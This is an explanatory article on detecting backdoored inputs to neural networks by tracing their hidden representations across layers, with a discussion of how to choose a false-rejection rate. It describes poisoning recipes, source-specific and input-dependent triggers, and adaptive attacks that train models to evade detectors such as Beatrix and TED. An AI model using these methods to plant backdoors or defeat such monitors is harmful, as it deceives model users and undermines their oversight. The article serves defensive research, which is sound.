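# Detecting backdoored inputs from the path of their hidden representations, and choosing a false-rejection rate

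## Backdoors and the decision a detector has to make

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. It appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. When the trigger is present, the network gives the output the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a person with high privileges, or a driving system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan". The threat exists because most users of large networks download a finished model or pay someone else to train one.

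Researchers have published defences against backdoors since 2018, and one family of these defences checks inputs while the model is in use. A detector in this family follows each input through the network, layer by layer, and rejects it if its path differs too much from the paths of inputs the defender trusts. The defender has to set a threshold for this difference, and at almost any threshold the detector will reject some harmless inputs. The share of harmless inputs rejected is the false-rejection rate, which the defender usually picks in advance.

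### Layers, activations and classes

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. It does so in stages, or layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer *i* computes

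*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ),

where *a*₀ is the picture itself, *w*ᵢ holds the weights, *b*ᵢ the constants, and φ is the non-linear function. The numbers in *a*ᵢ are activations, each the output of one "neuron". After the last hidden layer a function called softmax turns the result into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

A training procedure runs labelled examples through the network and automatically adjusts the weights so that the network's answers move closer to the labels. The user then checks accuracy on a validation set of examples not used in training.

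The vector *a*ᵢ is an input's hidden representation at layer *i*. A network with twelve hidden layers turns each picture into twelve vectors, and that sequence, or some summary of it, is the picture's propagation path. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record this path.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

A network learns its weights from training examples, so an attacker who can alter some of the examples can alter the weights. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a small case to test a detector. They took 50,000 handwritten digits, stamped a nine-pixel square into the bottom right corner of 600 of them, and labelled all 600 as "7" whatever the digit really was. A network trained on the mixture classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, slightly more than the 98.62% for a network trained without the stamped digits. It classified 99.86% of the digits that carried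 the square as 7.

The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. In the poisoned data, the square always appears with the label "7", the target class. Weights that respond to the square therefore reduce the training error, and training produces them. Such attacks are usually described by their poisoning rate, the share of the training data that was altered (1.2% here), and their attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

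A validation set does not expose the backdoor because none of its inputs carry the trigger. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and sometimes below it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored traffic-sign network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. When they averaged the activations of that network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies small filters across the image), they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. This observation is the basis for looking inside the network, because a trigger that does not show up in the accuracy figures may still change the activations.

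Stamping and relabelling training examples is the simplest way to plant a backdoor. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels sees nothing wrong. Other attackers control the whole training run or edit the weights of a finished model. A backdoor can also survive further training. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, and the new network's accuracy still fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger appeared. The concern has grown as sharing models has become common. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector partly on LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images, after an attack that poisons only LLaVA's image encoder and leaves its language model unchanged.

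### Kinds of trigger

The nine-pixel square is a fixed trigger, meaning the same pattern works on every picture. Many early defences relied on this by searching for a candidate pattern, pasting it onto clean images and checking whether nearly all of them switched to one class. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, defeated this test with input-dependent triggers. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each picture, and trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different picture, so a defender who recovers one trigger learns little about the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 99.32% of pictures with their own trigger were classified as the target class, while 88.16% of pictures with another picture's trigger were still classified correctly.

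Triggers also differ in which pictures they work on. The square sends any digit to "7", so its backdoor is source-agnostic. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from certain original classes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) imagine a face-recognition system that mistakes a dishonest system administrator for the chief executive when he shows the trigger, but still recognises everyone else correctly when they show it. To plant such a backdoor, they added two groups of images to the training data: pictures from the source class with the trigger and the false label, and "cover" pictures from other classes with the trigger and their correct labels. The cover pictures train the network not to change its answer because of the trigger alone. With 2.1% of the training data contaminated, 97% of triggered pictures from the source class were classified as the target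 class, compared with 12.1% of triggered pictures from other classes.

This second distinction matters a good deal for detectors that read hidden representations. In a source-agnostic backdoor, the trigger largely determines the representation. Tang and colleagues pasted such a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. The representation of a triggered picture therefore looks unusual, because the rest of the picture hardly affects it. A source-specific backdoor makes the network use the trigger and the picture's ordinary features together, so the representation is closer to that of a clean picture.

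An attacker can combine both difficulties. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a source-specific backdoor with input-dependent triggers. On CIFAR-10, it made the model classify 98.40% of triggered pictures from the chosen class as the target class.

Source-specific backdoors also raise the question of whether a detector should reject a picture that carries the trigger but comes from a class on which the trigger has no effect. Mo and colleagues count such pictures as benign and report them separately from pictures without a trigger. On their CIFAR-10 test, an earlier detector, Beatrix, wrongly flagged 4.15% of the trigger-free pictures and 46.65% of the harmless triggered ones, a difference that a single false-positive rate would have hidden.

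### Three questions under one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean at least three tasks, and the results of one do not carry over to another.

A defender may need to decide whether a model as a whole is backdoored, normally before using it. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for example, describes a method that reconstructs, for each class, the pattern that would best push images into that class, and flags the model if one class stands out. A false positive in this setting is a clean model that the defender discards. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a test on model weights flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than usual, until a rescaling step fixed the problem. Such false-positive rates are based on small counts because each trial requires a trained model.

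A defender who holds a training set may want to know whether it is poisoned and remove the bad examples. Any triggered examples are already in the data, which is a large advantage. Each false positive removes one good training example.

Path-based detectors mainly address whether an incoming input contains a trigger, and the error rates below are for this task. The model is in service, inputs arrive one at a time, and the detector must classify each one before the system acts on it. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) compare this type of detector to a firewall. A false positive means that the system refuses a legitimate user or sends a harmless picture to a human for checking.

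Papers do not always keep the three separate. Mo and colleagues describe their input-level goal as both determining whether the model is backdoored from the inputs it classifies and identifying the malicious inputs. Gao and colleagues conclude from a triggered input that the model is very likely backdoored. This is sound if the input really is triggered, but a rejection alone is much weaker evidence, since a detector with a false-rejection rate of 1% will reject about ten in every thousand clean inputs even when the model has no backdoor. Knowing that a model is backdoored also does not establish which inputs are triggered. A defender may know for certain that the digit network has a backdoor with target class "7" and still be unable to tell a real 7 from a 3 stamped with the trigger.

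### What the defender has and lacks

A threat model sets out what each side is assumed to know and be able to do. In the usual one, the defender has the model, including the activations of every layer, and a clean calibration set, which is a modest number of trusted, trigger-free inputs that show what normal behaviour looks like. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the field. The set's size varies widely. Mo and colleagues gave each detector in one comparison 1,000 clean images, while Huang and colleagues use only 64 to 128, which may come from an unrelated collection.

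A defender may lack either asset. *STEP* (2026), on audio models, assumes a defender who sees only the predicted label, as a customer of an online service would. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) works without hidden representations or clean samples. Neither defender can use a propagation path, because computing one requires access to the hidden representations.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, has no examples of triggered inputs, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The defender can use the calibration set to estimate how many clean inputs a given threshold will reject, but can't estimate how many triggered inputs it will catch without examples of them. Published detection rates come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and could therefore make as many triggered inputs as they needed.

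The defender may also be guarding a model that has no backdoor. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which deals with training sets, notes that when the data contain no poisoned samples, the detection rate is undefined but the false-positive rate can still be measured. The same holds for incoming inputs. On a clean model, false rejections block valid inputs without stopping any backdoor attack. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model.

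### The error rates

Suppose a detector examines 2,200 inputs, of which 200 carry a working trigger. The numbers are invented.

| | Rejected | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Triggered inputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The false-rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, here 100 of 2,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that it rejects, 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it accepts, 20 of 200, or 10%. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that were triggered, 180 of 280, or about 64%. Unlike the other rates, precision changes with the proportion of triggered inputs in the traffic.

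Gao and colleagues use the terms FRR and FAR, while Mo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR), where "positive" means "flagged as triggered". FPR is therefore the same quantity as FRR, and TPR is the detection rate. Outside this field, the meanings of "false rejection" and "false acceptance" can be reversed. The medical paper *Wavelet Based Method for Congestive Heart Failure Recognition by Three Confirmation Functions* uses "false rejection" for a sick patient whom the test misses and "false acceptance" for a healthy one whom it flags. A reader who meets an unfamiliar FRR should check which group is in the denominator.

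All these rates depend on the chosen threshold, but the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the detection rate against the FRR at every possible threshold. The detector gives every input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles clean ones. Pairing each of the 200 triggered inputs with each of the 2,000 clean ones gives 400,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the triggered input has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every triggered input scores higher than every clean one.

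A defender cannot tell from a high AUROC how well a detector will perform at the threshold in use. Some papers therefore also report a second figure. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, gives the detection rate at an FRR of 5%.

### Why one error rises when the other falls

The anomaly scores of clean inputs might form a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of triggered inputs a second curve of the same width centered at 3. The curves overlap between the peaks, where a somewhat unusual clean input and a fairly inconspicuous triggered one can have the same score. The detector rejects every input that scores above a threshold. The FRR is the area under the clean curve to the right of the threshold, and the FAR is the area under the triggered curve to its left.

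Moving the line to the right spares clean inputs and lets more triggered ones through. For these two bells the exchange runs as follows.

| Threshold | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row because the bell curves are the same throughout. Even with this high AUROC, a defender willing to reject only one clean input in a thousand would miss more than half of the attacks.

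Real detectors show the same trade-off, though it is sometimes weaker. On the digit network with the nine-pixel square, Gao and colleagues found that lowering the FRR from 3% to 2% to 1% raised the FAR from 0.75% to 1.1% to 1.85%. The trade-off almost disappears when the two groups of scores hardly overlap. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the threshold steadily reduced false positives while the detection rate stayed near 100%.

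The distance between the two bell curves depends on the attack as well as the detector. A trigger that produces more ordinary activations shifts the triggered curve left, so it overlaps more with the clean one. The clean curve does not move, so the FRR that the defender measured on the calibration set stays the same, and the defender cannot tell from it that the FAR has risen.

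## Signatures in a single layer, and which layer to read

The gap between clean and triggered scores also depends on which activations the detector reads. The first detectors of this kind read one layer, usually the last hidden layer. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explained in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* why a trigger should leave a trace there. A backdoored network labels both a genuine 7 and a 3 stamped with the trigger as "7", but the first image has the features of a 7 and the second has the features of a 3 plus the trigger, so their activations should differ.

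### From groups of examples to single inputs

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, cleans a training set without trusted data. It trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every example, and groups the examples by label. Within each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two clusters, assigning each to the nearer cluster centre. It splits even a clean class in two, so it needs a further test of whether one cluster is poisoned. The clusters' relative sizes are one clue. With 15% of a digit class poisoned, the clusters held about 85% and 15% of the examples, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable test retrains the network without the suspect cluster and checks whether the new network labels that cluster's examples differently. On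 handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example:

score(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

Here *R*(*x*) is the example's representation, *R̄* is the average for its label, and *v* is the direction in which the representations under that label vary most. When the poisoned examples form a group far from the rest, *v* points roughly along the direction that separates them, so they get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues removed the top scorers and retrained. When they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, usually ten or fewer remained after the removal. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network classified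 only 2% of triggered test images as the target class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code.

Both methods need a batch of poisoned examples, because a single example forms no cluster and barely changes *v*. They also perform poorly on source-specific backdoors. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Tang and colleagues found that activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of clean classes to catch 95% of the classes that such backdoors target.

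Their own detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), uses information from the other classes. It treats a representation as a sum,

*r* = *μ*ₜ + *ε*,

where *μ*ₜ is what all members of class *t* have in common and *ε* is variation such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that *ε* follows the same distribution in every class and estimates that distribution from clean images. For each class it then compares two explanations of the representations: one bell-shaped cloud around a single centre, or two clouds of the same shape around different centres. It flags a class when the second explanation wins by far more than it does in other classes. At the same 95% detection rate, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes.

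SCAn can also test incoming images by adding each one to its predicted class and checking which cluster it joins. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it does this reliably. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that an attacker could get past a login system dozens of times before then.

### Beatrix: which channels fire together

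Beatrix, which Ma and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, checks each input individually by comparing it with clean images of the class the network assigned to it.

A convolutional layer has several channels, each holding one filter's output at every position in the image. With *n* channels and *m* positions, the representation is a table *v* with *n* rows and *m* columns. Beatrix computes the Gram matrix

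*G* = *v vᵀ*,

whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the activation of channel *i* times that of channel *j*, summed over all positions. The entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

*Gᵖ* = (*vᵖ*(*vᵖ*)*ᵀ*)^(1/*p*),

by raising every activation to the power *p*, multiplying and summing as before, and taking the *p*-th root of each entry. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues tried orders up to nine and found little improvement beyond the fourth.

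An invented layer with two channels and four positions illustrates the point of the products.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Mean of A, of B | A×B entry, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 20 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Triggered input | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 12 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The channel means match, so a detector that compares means cannot distinguish the two inputs. The A×A and B×B entries also match, at 20 each at order 1. Only the A×B entry differs, because the channels peak in the same places in the clean input and alternate in the triggered one. The triggered entry falls from 60% of the clean one at order 1 to 40% at order 4.

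Ma and colleagues make the same argument for whole groups of inputs. If a group's representations have mean *u* and covariance *S* (the table of how the features vary together), the expected Gram matrix is *uuᵀ* + *S*. Two groups with equal means but different covariances therefore have different expected Gram matrices.

Beatrix computes an anomaly score from the matrices by comparing each entry with its normal range. The range extends ten median absolute deviations (MADs) either side of the entry's median over the clean images of the class. The MAD is the median distance of the entry's values in those images from that median. An entry scores zero if it is inside its range, and otherwise scores its distance from the nearer limit divided by that limit. The anomaly score is the average over all entries and orders.

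Suppose the clean A×B entries in the example have a median of 20 and a MAD of 0.5. The range is then 15 to 25, and the triggered input's 12 contributes (15 − 12)/15 = 0.2. If the MAD were 1, the range would be 10 to 30 and the same input would contribute nothing. Triggers are therefore harder to detect in classes whose clean images vary a lot.

Ma and colleagues preferred medians to means and standard deviations because a few odd images hardly move a median, and the defender may have few images. They also found that about 60% of the features did not follow a bell curve, although SCAn assumes they do. To set the threshold, they repeatedly held out some clean images, scored them against ranges computed from the rest, and took a chosen percentile of the scores, such as the 95th.

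Beatrix detected 99.8% of images with Nguyen and Tran's input-dependent triggers on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% and 28.6% for SCAn. The tests used 30 clean images per class and 4,000 test images, half of them triggered. Given that split, Beatrix's 95.4% precision on CIFAR-10 implies a false-rejection rate of about 4.8%.

Results outside images were weaker. On a classifier of toxic comments, at an FRR of 5%, Beatrix detected 89.8% of comments whose trigger replaced letters with lookalikes and 75.2% of comments whose trigger was a sentence a language model wrote separately for each one.

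Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. During training, the attacker adds a penalty that pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of clean images from the target class. Ma and colleagues stress that a penalty strong enough to defeat Beatrix also ruins the model. But even a moderate penalty was quite effective. On CIFAR-10, raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered detection at an FRR of 1% from 87.2% to 51.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%.

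### The assumption of separability

These four methods assume that, among the inputs the network assigns to one class, the triggered ones lie some distance from the clean ones in the chosen layer, but they measure that distance differently. Activation clustering uses straight-line distance between compressed activations, and spectral signatures use distance along one direction. SCAn scales distance by the normal variation within a class, and Beatrix measures how far the Gram matrix entries fall outside their clean ranges.

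Tran and colleagues state a version of the assumption precisely. Let clean and poisoned representations have means *μ*_D and *μ*_W, let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let *ε* be the poisoned share of the class, below one half. They prove that if

‖*μ*_D − *μ*_W‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

then some cut-off along *v* puts fewer than a share *ε* of each group on the wrong side. With 5% poison, the means must lie about 11*σ* apart, and with 1% about 24*σ*. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can work at shorter distances. But the formula makes clear why rare poison is harder to find this way.

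For simple triggers, the assumption mostly held even when a class was naturally varied. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", their method still removed every poisoned car from it. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated the poison with about 99.9% accuracy. In both cases the poison came from classes that the network had learned to distinguish from the target class.

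In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that many classical defences work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary by input. Beatrix can handle such triggers, but it and the older methods fail when a backdoor is both source-specific and input-dependent. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, object to class-wide statistics because these can flag harmless variation and miss poison that blends into the class. Their detector uses clean reference images to reconstruct each sample's expected features, then examines how the actual features differ. Across twelve attacks on three image datasets, it averaged detection rates above 99.5% with false-positive rates below 2%.

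### Finding the layer with the widest gap

The distance between clean and triggered inputs changes from layer to layer, so detection depends on the layer as well as the statistic. Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because detection on the digits was better that way. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last block of their network because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender has no triggered images, so they cannot compare layers this way.

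Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, examined every layer under six attacks. At each layer they averaged the activations of clean images from the target class to get a centroid, then measured the cosine similarity between the centroid and the activations of other images. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.

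In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class turned towards the centroid first. Triggered images stayed further away until a later layer, where the trigger took effect, and then moved towards the centroid too. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest between these two shifts, and it had sometimes almost closed by the last feature layer.

The defender can still observe where the clean images change most sharply. For each class, Jebreel and colleagues compute the average similarity of clean images to their centroid at each layer in the second half of the network. They call the layer with the largest rise over the previous one the layer of interest. If the averages from layer 5 to layer 10 were 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78, 0.93 and 0.97 (invented numbers), the layer of interest would be layer 9, where the average rises by 0.15. In their experiments, the widest gap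 was at the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it, with one exception, so the detector uses all three.

For an incoming image that the network assigns to class *t*, the detector adds up the three cosine similarities and rejects the image if

sum < *μ*ₜ − *τσ*ₜ,

where *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the same sum over the clean images of that class. Jebreel and colleagues set *τ* to 2.5. They also tried straight-line distance in place of cosine similarity. Against input-dependent triggers on CIFAR-10, with the same *τ*, it caught 53% of triggered images, while cosine similarity caught 99%. The direction of the activations seems to carry more of the signal than their size.

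Averaged over the six attacks, the detection rate was 98.09% with an FRR of 1.34% on CIFAR-10, and 100% with an FRR of 5.92% on GTSRB. None of the attacks was source-specific. With the same *τ*, the FRR was more than four times as high on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, and both rates exceed the 0.6% that a normal distribution would give for 2.5 standard deviations. Part of the reason may be that the defender had about 100 clean images per class on CIFAR-10 but about 29 on GTSRB, which makes *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ less certain on GTSRB.

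The detector also still worked fairly well when the attacker trained the network with a penalty that aligned triggered images with the centroids. Detection of a small fixed square trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.38% to 94.20% while the model stayed usable. A slightly stronger penalty cut detection to 24.20% but lowered clean accuracy from about 91% to 80%, which a user would probably notice.

### When the last layer is the wrong one

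Jebreel and colleagues ran three detectors on the same backdoor, a small fixed square on GTSRB images. To separate the effect of the layer from that of the statistic, they applied each detector to the last feature layer and then to the layers their own method had picked.

| Detector | Detection rate, last feature layer | Detection rate, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.30% | 96.32% |
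| SCAn | 46.05% | 86.19% |
| Cosine test | 1.31% | 99.99% |

Each detector's false-rejection rate changed by less than two percentage points. So activation clustering had looked useless on this backdoor mainly because it was reading the wrong layer. The cosine test did no better at that layer, which suggests that a more sophisticated statistic may not make up for a poor choice of layer.

The best layer also depends on the attack. Jebreel and colleagues applied the cosine test to single layers of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. They tested it against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and against the input-dependent attack of Nguyen and Tran. Layer 9 is the last feature layer and layer 10 is the output layer.

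| Detection rate by layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Three layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 0.01% | 0.00% | 68.82% | 98.08% | 59.82% | 0.00% | 91.04% |
| Input-dependent | 61.09% | 78.65% | 88.81% | 99.65% | 99.10% | 2.36% | 99.12% |

Reading only layer 9 would have worked well against the input-dependent triggers but would have missed two in five warped images. Layer 6 catches most images with input-dependent triggers but no warped ones. Reading three layers together protects against choosing a bad layer, but its detection rate against warping was seven percentage points lower than that of layer 8 alone. The widest gap fell outside the three layers in only one case, a warping attack on GTSRB, and the detector still caught every triggered image there.

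Studies of other kinds of model don't agree on one layer either. *Plato's Form* (2026) cites earlier studies that place backdoor behaviour in large language models mainly in the intermediate layers. *Defending the Edge* (2025) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may be malicious. It favours the layer just before the classifier, which let the defence cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.35%, compared with 10.63% for a middle layer. Joining early, middle and late layers into one long vector left the rate at 92.84%, apparently because ordinary differences between participants masked the malicious ones. Reading more layers therefore helps only if the detector combines them in a way that keeps the signal.

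A defender who reads only one layer therefore has to guess where an unknown attack will show up, and cannot tell from clean inputs whether the guess is wrong. In the warping test, the detector at the output layer had an FRR of 0.65%, lower than at layer 8, but detected none of the backdoored inputs.

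## Following an input by its nearest neighbours at each layer

A defender can avoid relying on a single layer by recording information about the input at every layer and judging it all together. Mo and colleagues presented such a detector, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. At each layer, TED measures how close the input is to clean examples of the class the network predicts for it.

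A picture of a 3 with a trigger for "7" enters the network with the strokes of a 3 but is classified as a 7. Along the way, its activations must move from the neighbourhood of the 3s to that of the 7s. The activations of a genuine 7 don't make this move. The method is called "topological" because it depends on which points are neighbours rather than on how far apart they are.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already used neighbours at each layer to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a network without a backdoor err. At every layer, they found the training examples whose activations were closest to the input's and counted how many had a label other than the network's answer. They treated a change in the neighbours' labels between lower and higher layers as a sign of a mistake. On distorted images and images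 from classes outside the training data, their measure of support for the answer stayed below 10%, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%.

That method needs changes to detect backdoored inputs. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, a triggered input's nearest training examples may be poisoned too. Those examples carry the target label, so they would make the model's answer look well supported. TED therefore compares the input only with a clean calibration set. It also replaces the count of disagreeing neighbours with a rank.

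### How TED builds the path

The defender picks *m* clean inputs from each of the *c* classes, runs all *cm* of them through the network, and stores their activations at each of *N* layers. When a new input *x* arrives, the network assigns it a class *ŷ*. At layer *l*, TED then computes the distance between the activations of *x* and those of every stored input, sorts the stored inputs from nearest to farthest, and looks for the first one that belongs to *ŷ*. The position of that input in the list is the rank:

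*K*ₗ(*x*) = the smallest *k* such that the *k*-th nearest stored input at layer *l* belongs to *ŷ*.

The propagation path is the list [*K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*_N].

A rank of 1 means that the closest stored input belongs to the predicted class. The largest possible rank is (*c* − 1)*m* + 1, or 181 with 20 stored inputs from each of ten classes, and it occurs when every stored input from the other classes is closer. A layer that did not separate the classes at all would give an average rank of (*cm* + 1)/(*m* + 1), or about 9.6 with the same numbers. So a rank of 5 is only weak evidence that the input belongs to the class, and a rank of 60 means that the input lies firmly among other classes.

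The method records the rank of the nearest member of the class instead of its distance because distances from different layers are not on the same scale. One reason is that layers differ in size. In the small network that Mo and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the first convolutional layer produces 18,432 numbers and the second 4,096. If two pictures differed by 0.1 in every one of those numbers, the straight-line distance between them would be about 13.6 at the first layer and 6.4 at the second, although they would be equally unlike each other at both. Activations can also be larger in one layer than in another. A rank depends only on the order of the distances within a layer, so multiplying them all by the same positive factor leaves it unchanged, and ranks from different layers are all positions in a list of the same length.

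### A worked example

Suppose a network has four layers and two classes, cat and dog, and the defender has stored three clean cats (C1 to C3) and three clean dogs (D1 to D3). The network labels two new pictures "dog". One is a real dog, and the other is a cat with a trigger whose target class is "dog". All the numbers are invented.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
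| **Real dog:** stored inputs, nearest first | C3 D2 D1 C1 D3 C2 | D2 D1 C3 D3 C1 C2 | D2 D1 D3 C3 C1 C2 | D1 D2 D3 C3 C1 C2 |
| Distance to nearest dog | 31 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Triggered cat:** stored inputs, nearest first | C2 C1 C3 D1 D3 D2 | C1 C2 C3 D3 D1 D2 | C1 D3 C2 D1 D2 C3 | D3 D1 D2 C1 C3 C2 |
| Distance to nearest dog | 38 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Rank | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

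The distances shrink from layer to layer for both pictures and are nearly equal at layer 3. The ranks are easier to tell apart. At the first two layers, all three stored cats are closer to the triggered cat than any dog is, which gives the worst possible rank, 4. The trigger starts to take effect at layer 3, and by layer 4 the picture is among the dogs. A detector that used only layer 4 would not flag it.

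Even the real dog's nearest neighbour at layer 1 is a cat, perhaps because the two photographs have similar backgrounds. Early layers respond more to edges and colours than to what the picture shows, so clean inputs often have somewhat higher ranks there, and TED has to learn how much higher is normal.

### From path to anomaly score

To learn it, TED computes the path of every stored input by comparing it with the others. It then fits a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) to these paths. PCA treats each path as a point with *N* coordinates and finds the directions in which the points vary most. Mo and colleagues fitted the detector with PyOD, a free library of outlier detectors.

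The library first standardises the ranks by subtracting the average clean rank at each layer and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the six stored paths in the example have average ranks of 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 and 1.17 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.37. The real dog's path of 2, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.4, and the triggered cat's path of 4, 4, 2, 1 becomes 5.0, 5.7, 2.2, −0.4. The dog lies about 1.4 units from the average clean path and the cat about 7.9. Standardising gives a rise in rank more weight at layers where clean ranks vary less, so one extra step adds 2 units at layer 1 and 2.7 at layer 3.

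The anomaly score of a standardised path *z*, in the code that Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.models.pca*, provides, is

*s*(*z*) = Σₖ ‖*z* − *v*ₖ‖ / *w*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is the *k*-th principal direction, a vector of length 1, and *w*ₖ is the share of the clean paths' variance that lies along it. Zhao explains the weights as giving more influence to directions in which normal data vary little, since outliers stand out most clearly there. The formula does less of this than the explanation suggests. Because *v*ₖ has length 1, each distance ‖*z* − *v*ₖ‖ can differ from ‖*z*‖ by at most 1, so for a path far from the average the score depends almost entirely on how far away it is and hardly at all on the direction.

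TED tests for any path that is far from the average clean one, rather than specifically for a path that starts near one class and ends near another, so a clean input with an unusual path will also score high. TED rejects an input whose score exceeds a threshold. Mo and colleagues usually set this threshold so that 5% of the stored paths scored above it, but they also tried a cut-off at four standard deviations from the mean.

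Clean pictures that the network misclassifies are likely to have unusual paths. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, TED looks for the nearest stored cats, but at the early layers the nearest stored pictures are dogs, as they would be for a triggered dog. Rejecting such a picture does little harm, because the network's answer was wrong anyway. In the main CIFAR-10 test described below, the backdoored network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary pictures, so such errors may account for a substantial share of the clean inputs that TED rejected. Misclassified pictures among the stored inputs also have high ranks, which widens the range that TED treats as normal.

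### An attack that blurs the last layer

Mo and colleagues wanted to test detectors on a backdoor for which clean and triggered inputs are hard to separate in a single layer. Their backdoor, which they called SSDT for "source-specific and dynamic-trigger", uses triggers that depend on the input.

The attacker trains the classifier together with a trigger generator, as in the attack of Nguyen and Tran. The classifier learns to assign the target class only to pictures from the victim class that carry the trigger made for them. Clean pictures, triggered pictures from other classes, and pictures carrying a trigger made for a different picture all keep their correct labels. This training prevents the network from relying on the trigger alone, so the activations of triggered and clean pictures become more alike.

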